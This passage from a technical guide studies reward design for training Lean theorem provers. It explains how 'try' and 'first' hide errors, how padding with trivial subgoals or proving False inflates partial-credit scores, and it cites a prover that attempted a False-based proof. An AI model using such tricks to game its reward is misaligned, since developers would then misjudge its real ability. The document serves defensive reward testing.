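1. Get the verdict on the original script, and continue only if the proof failed.
2. Remove the combinators that catch errors, as in the removal test, so that `try t` becomes `t`.
3. Run the new script and score its log.

Removing `try` works for the version with one `try` around everything, because it restores the plain proof. It doesn't work for the twin, because `linarith` then fails on x² < 5 and Lean abandons the block before it reaches the invented lemma. The log again contains one error, so the score is still −0.1.

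The program can fix this by replacing `try t` with a bullet, `· t`. Lean recovers from errors in bullets, so it reaches the invented lemma too, and the twin becomes identical to the plain proof. But this only works for tactics that either close a goal or fail, such as `exact`, `linarith` and `omega`. A bullet around `simp` would produce an error whenever `simp` simplified a goal without closing it.

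Other combinators are harder to strip. `first` has no obvious plain form because any of its alternatives could be the one that matters. Removing `repeat` from `repeat constructor` can change what the proof does, since `constructor` on its own splits a goal only once and the repeated version may split it many times.

Stripping can also undo real progress. If the program kept only `exact h` from the fallback script for `bounds`, the script would no longer prove two of its three goals. Developers can avoid this by stripping only the combinators that the removal test classifies as masking, but this takes many more Lean runs than stripping everything, which needs one per failed proof.

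The stripped script must never affect the verdict. Many finished proofs depend on a caught error, as `month_length` does, and stripping would turn them into failures. Rewriting can also turn a failure into a success. In the example where `first` accepted `constructor` and never tried `omega`, a program that tests each alternative separately would find a proof, but the model didn't submit that proof and shouldn't be rewarded for it.

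### Recording the errors that combinators catch

The program can replace the combinators instead of removing them, using versions that behave the same way but report the errors they catch. Lean users have wanted this for their own work. Massot (2024), in *Tactic combinator showing all errors*, asked for a form of `first` that shows the error from every alternative. Kyle Miller posted a sketch called `first'` within two hours. It runs an alternative and, if that fails, runs the rest. If the rest fail too, it logs the first error and throws the last one.

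Other participants soon found that the sketch loses errors when there are more than two alternatives. With three, an inner step logs the second error and throws the third. The outer step catches the third error and restores the earlier state, which erases the second error's message. Only the first and third errors reach the log.

Thomas Murrills avoided this by joining the errors into one compound error, so that restoring the state can't erase them. His code, which he called "extremely cursed", logs each failure separately and then adds a summary that repeats them all, so three failed alternatives produce four messages. A reward that counts errors would have to ignore the summary.

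Damiano Testa suggested a trick that needs no new combinator. If the user adds `sorry` as the last alternative, the unused-tactic linter flags each earlier alternative that did nothing, but it doesn't show why.

The sketch also doesn't help with `try`. It reports errors only if every alternative fails, which never happens with `try`. A developer would need a separate version, such as this one:

```lean
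open Lean Elab Tactic

elab "try' " t:tacticSeq : tactic => do
  try withoutRecover (evalTactic t)
  catch e => logInfo e.toMessageData
```

If t fails, Lean restores the earlier state before writing the message, so the message survives. The code logs it as information because the failure may be harmless. The training program can decide later whether to count it.

For the twin, `try'` records a failed `linarith` and an unknown identifier, and Lean adds the unsolved-goals error. If the program counts all three, the twin scores −0.3, lower than the plain proof's score. If it ignores the unsolved-goals error whenever the script has recorded a specific error, the twin and the plain proof both score −0.2.

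Nested combinators are still a problem, because an outer one can restore the state and erase what an inner one recorded. Rossel (2024), in *Restore deletes info*, lost even a plain "hello" message this way. Murrills pointed out in a February 2026 discussion that Lean has a lower-level function that catches errors without restoring the state, so a developer can save the messages before restoring it. This doesn't help when one `try` surrounds the whole proof, because Lean stops at the first failure and never reaches a second.

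Recording errors also makes fallbacks look worse than single guesses. If five alternatives in a `first` all fail on one goal, the program records five errors, while a script that tries only one of them produces one. The developer could count at most one failure per open goal, but the program would then mostly be counting goals, and the messages would add little.

### Counting completed subgoals

Some proof-repair systems already separate the working parts of a failed proof from the rest. *APOLLO* (2025) describes a module called the Sorrifier. It sends the proof to Lean, finds the part that contains each error, and either fixes that part or replaces it with `sorry`. It repeats this until no errors remain. *MechMath* (2026) describes a system with a similar module. The system then turns each `sorry` into a new subgoal and tries to prove it.

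Neither system uses the result as a reward, but a developer could. If a failed script creates s subgoals and completes c of them without an error or a placeholder, its score might be

$$R = 0.3 \times \frac{c}{s}$$

The plain proof and its twin both complete one of three subgoals, so both score 0.1. The version with one `try` around everything scores 0, because Lean undoes the split and leaves the original statement unproved. The program has to add a `sorry` for each goal still open at the end of a script, since a suppressed failure produces no error at the tactic that failed.

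The number of runs needed depends on how the proof is organised. With bullets, Lean reports all the errors at once, so a second run is often enough. Without them, each run may reveal only the next error, so a proof with five faulty steps could need six runs.

The new fault is that a model can choose its own subgoals. If it adds ten lines such as `have : 1 = 1 := rfl` to the plain proof, it completes 11 of 13 subgoals and scores about 0.25. It can also put the whole difficulty into one impossible subgoal:

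```lean
  have key : False := by linarith
  exact key.elim
```

Anything follows from `False`, so the second line proves the theorem from `key`. The script completes one of two subgoals and scores 0.15, more than the honest proof, although it proves nothing. Models do write such proofs. *OProver* (David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes an attempt at a Putnam problem that tries to prove `False` and then uses it to close the theorem.

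The program can reject this trick by counting a subgoal as complete only if everything it depends on is also complete. Trivial subgoals need a different solution, such as a list of subgoals written before training and shared by all attempts at a theorem. Dafny's verifier provides such a list automatically, which is why Ma, Zhang and colleagues could safely use partial credit. For Lean, a person or another model would have to write the list, and a poor list would penalise proofs that take a different approach.

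Extracting subgoals as text can change their meaning, because Lean normally omits some type information when it prints a goal. For example, 1/2 = 0 is false for real numbers but true for natural numbers, because Lean rounds natural-number division down. The *APOLLO* system therefore makes Lean print the types, so that extraction can't make a subgoal trivial.

### Ignoring the messages

A much simpler method puts almost all failures into one class. A proof that Lean can't parse might score −0.2, and every other failed proof −0.1. `try` can't hide a syntax error, because Lean has to parse the script before running it. This method needs no extra runs, and the model gains nothing by suppressing errors. But it gives `skip` the same score as a proof with one small mistake, and once the model has learned Lean's syntax, the reward hardly distinguishes between failures.

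In a similar test, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score. Their results were close to those of the full method.

The last option is to drop grading and use the verdict alone. OProver's training shows that this can produce a strong prover. In each round, the model writes a proof or revises its last one. If Lean verifies the proof, the round earns 0.8, plus 0.2 if the format is correct. Otherwise it earns 0. The training program compares all the rounds for one theorem, up to 32 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 32-billion-parameter one. It leaves out theorems on which all attempts fail or all succeed.

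The larger model solved 93.3% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, each of which could include several rounds. Its developers didn't compare this reward with a graded one, so the result doesn't show that the verdict alone works best. The reward also has the usual drawback of a binary reward on hard theorems.

The table shows the scores under each method. The first four rows use −0.1 per error, and the recording method ignores the unsolved-goals error if it has recorded a specific error.

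| Method | Plain proof | Twin with two `try` lines | One `try` around the proof | Extra Lean runs per failed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalising | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Remove `try` | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Replace `try` with bullets | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Record caught errors | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Completed subgoals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 or more |
| One class | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
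| Verdict alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Testing a reward before training

Developers can test a reward function on pairs like these before training. This is similar to fuzzing, in which software engineers run a program on many automatically altered inputs to find its bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to programs that check answers during reinforcement learning. The tasks were simple maths problems, calls to software tools and short Python functions.

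Ray wrote a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one for each task and ran both on the same altered answers. If the buggy checker accepts an answer that the strict one rejects, a model could probably exploit the difference. The strict checkers accepted no wrong answers, while the buggy ones accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs.

These faults were easy to find. A search given only the rewards found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 maths trials, and within four in all 100. Ray added the fixes one at a time to see which helped. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong maths answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more exactly eliminated the remaining 28.

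Ray planted the bugs and didn't train a language model, so the results don't show how quickly a real prover would find a fault in its reward. But the method is easy to adapt. For Lean, the developer uses one reward function and two versions of each failed proof:

1. Collect several hundred failed proofs from the prover.
2. Alter each one in several ways, for example by adding `try` to a failing tactic.
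3. Run Lean on both versions and record the verdicts, the logs and the goals that each version proves.
4. Score both and list the pairs in which the score changed when it shouldn't have.

| Change to a failed proof | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Put `try` around a failing tactic | stay the same |
| Use `first \| t \| skip` or a custom macro instead of `try` | stay the same |
| Add ten lines of `skip` | stay the same |
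| Replace a failing step with `sorry` | not rise |
| Add a proof of 1 = 1 | stay the same |
| Prove one more part of the theorem | rise |

The last row is necessary because a reward that gives every failure the same score would pass all the other tests. An error count fails the `sorry` test as well as the `try` test when the failing step has its own logged error. The share of completed subgoals fails the test with 1 = 1. One class and the verdict alone fail only the last row, because they ignore partial progress.

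The developer should also check how many of the altered proofs Lean could parse. One of the existing checkers in Ray's study rejected every wrong answer, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A set of altered proofs full of syntax errors would be equally misleading.

With 500 failed proofs and six changes to each, the test needs about 3,500 Lean runs, which would take about three minutes at the speed of the Kimina Lean Server benchmark. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs shows a gain from hiding errors, the true share of pairs that do is probably below 1%. If some pairs do show a gain, the developer can alter them again to look for related faults. In Ray's study, every altered answer was an exploit after one such round.

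### Messages for a model that repairs its proof

Many provers, including Ji and colleagues' model, read Lean's messages to revise their proofs, so hidden errors matter even if they don't affect the reward. In the `mixed` example, the plain log shows that `cube_lt_nine` doesn't exist, but that message doesn't contain the goal. The twin's unsolved-goals error shows both remaining goals and their hypotheses but doesn't mention the lemma, so the model may use it again. Some errors contain both kinds of information. For example, a failed `linarith` call also prints the hypotheses.

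A misleading error message can cause the model to make the wrong repair. According to *OProver*, the model usually responds to unsolved goals by adding intermediate lemmas or splitting the proof into cases. If Lean reports an unknown identifier, the model corrects the name or finds another lemma. If `try` hides the error from an invented lemma and Lean reports only the unsolved goal, the model could therefore reorganise a proof that only needed a different name.

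Removing multi-round feedback lowered the score of that model's 32-billion-parameter version from 93.3% to 88.4% on miniF2F and from 33.2% to 25.8% on ProofNet. Some of the loss comes from having fewer chances to write a proof, because this comparison removed the later rounds altogether.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, studied repair more directly. They started with 39,492 correct proofs and made 260,125 broken ones, in four ways:

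- replacing a lemma with a similar one (60% of the broken proofs)
- replacing one to three tactics with similar ones (24%)
- asking a language model to fill in several missing lines (10%)
- asking it to fill in one missing line (7%)

They kept only the versions that produced an error, then trained three models to repair broken proofs. The prompt contained the broken proof, the goal before the error, the line with the error and Lean's message. One version of the training also taught the models to explain the error. The table shows how many of 1,835 test proofs each model repaired in a single attempt.

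| Model | Before training | Trained with explanations | Trained without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

The much larger Goedel-Prover-V2-32B repaired 26.8% without this training. The explanations lowered the trained models' scores but helped DeepSeek-V3, which repaired 29% of the proofs when it read the trained Qwen model's explanations and 4% when it read the untrained model's.

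These results show that models can learn to repair proofs when they have Lean's feedback. Wang and colleagues never removed the error message or the goal from the prompt, so the results don't show how much the message contributes. Some of the broken proofs may contain masked errors, since an unsolved-goals error was enough to keep a proof in the dataset. The paper doesn't report those cases separately, so the effect of masked errors is also unknown. The broken proofs started as correct ones, so they may be easier to repair than a prover's own failures.

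In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen model trained without explanations to repair single tactics during proof search. With eight candidate tactics at each step, allowing one repair of each failed tactic raised the share of theorems proved from 34.8% to 38.7%. The repair rate varied greatly with the type of failure.

| Type of failure | Failed tactics | Repaired |
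|---|---|---|
| No progress, mostly from `simp` | 10,110 | 14.6% |
| Failed `apply` or `exact` | 1,600 | 13.2% |
| Unknown identifier | 7,164 | 5.4% |
| Type mismatch | 17,839 | 1.8% |
| Unsolved goals or timeout | 2,391 | 0.8% |

Here "repaired" means that Lean accepted the new tactic, even if the search never finished the proof. The last row is only weak evidence that masked errors are hard to repair, because that category also includes timeouts and the model saw the goal whichever error occurred. Type mismatches were almost as hard to repair, although their messages are specific.

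Researchers could test the effect of masking directly by putting `try` around the failing step in each of Wang and colleagues' test proofs and giving both versions to the same model. The difference in repair rates would measure how much masking hinders repair.

Until someone does this, it is sensible to return both the specific errors and the open goals. *h1* does so after every edit, although a `try` in the script would still hide the specific error. Recording is better than stripping here because it preserves the script's structure, so the messages refer to lines the model wrote. The model should also get Lean's full messages even if the reward puts all failures into one class. *OProver* uses the original messages because they contain names, types and goals that a simple category would omit.

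*ShannonProver* (2026) compares two versions of an AI system that writes cryptographic proofs. One saw only the next goal or the error message, while the other got a fuller report on the state of the proof. Both made errors at about the same rate, but the version with the fuller report spent much less effort recovering from them. The version that saw less was also more likely to choose a weak intermediate claim that passed immediately but made the rest of the proof harder.

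A reward can also encourage the model to keep its error messages informative, but only if a failed attempt gets part of the reward for a later success. In OProver's training, a failed round earns 0 even if its error message leads directly to a working proof. Hiding an error doesn't lower that round's reward, so a developer who uses this kind of reward should record the errors that the combinators catch.

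### Choosing between penalties and normalising

The right choice depends mainly on what the reward measures.

| Situation | Choice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reward uses only the verdict | neither | keep the reward, and return caught errors if the model repairs its proofs |
| Failed proofs get partial credit | normalise | score completed subgoals from a fixed list, or replace `try` with bullets |
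| Finished proofs are too long or hard to maintain | penalise | charge for inert tactics in finished proofs |
| Failed proofs get partial credit and finished proofs need tidying | both | normalise the failed proofs and charge only the finished ones |

Training on the verdict alone (the first row) is the best starting point for most developers, because it is simple and has already produced strong provers.

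Partial credit makes sense if too many useful theorems remain out of reach. The best evidence for it comes from the Dafny experiments. If a developer can write a fixed list of subgoals for Lean theorems, they should score the completed ones. Without such a list, replacing `try` with bullets is a reasonable second choice for scripts that mostly use `try` with tactics such as `linarith`. If the scripts rely heavily on `first` or custom macros, putting all failures in one class is safer.

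Penalties are better suited to making finished proofs shorter and tidier, though rewriting the proofs after training can often do this more safely. If the developer uses both penalties and normalising, the penalties should not apply to failed proofs, because they would bring back the score differences that normalising removes.
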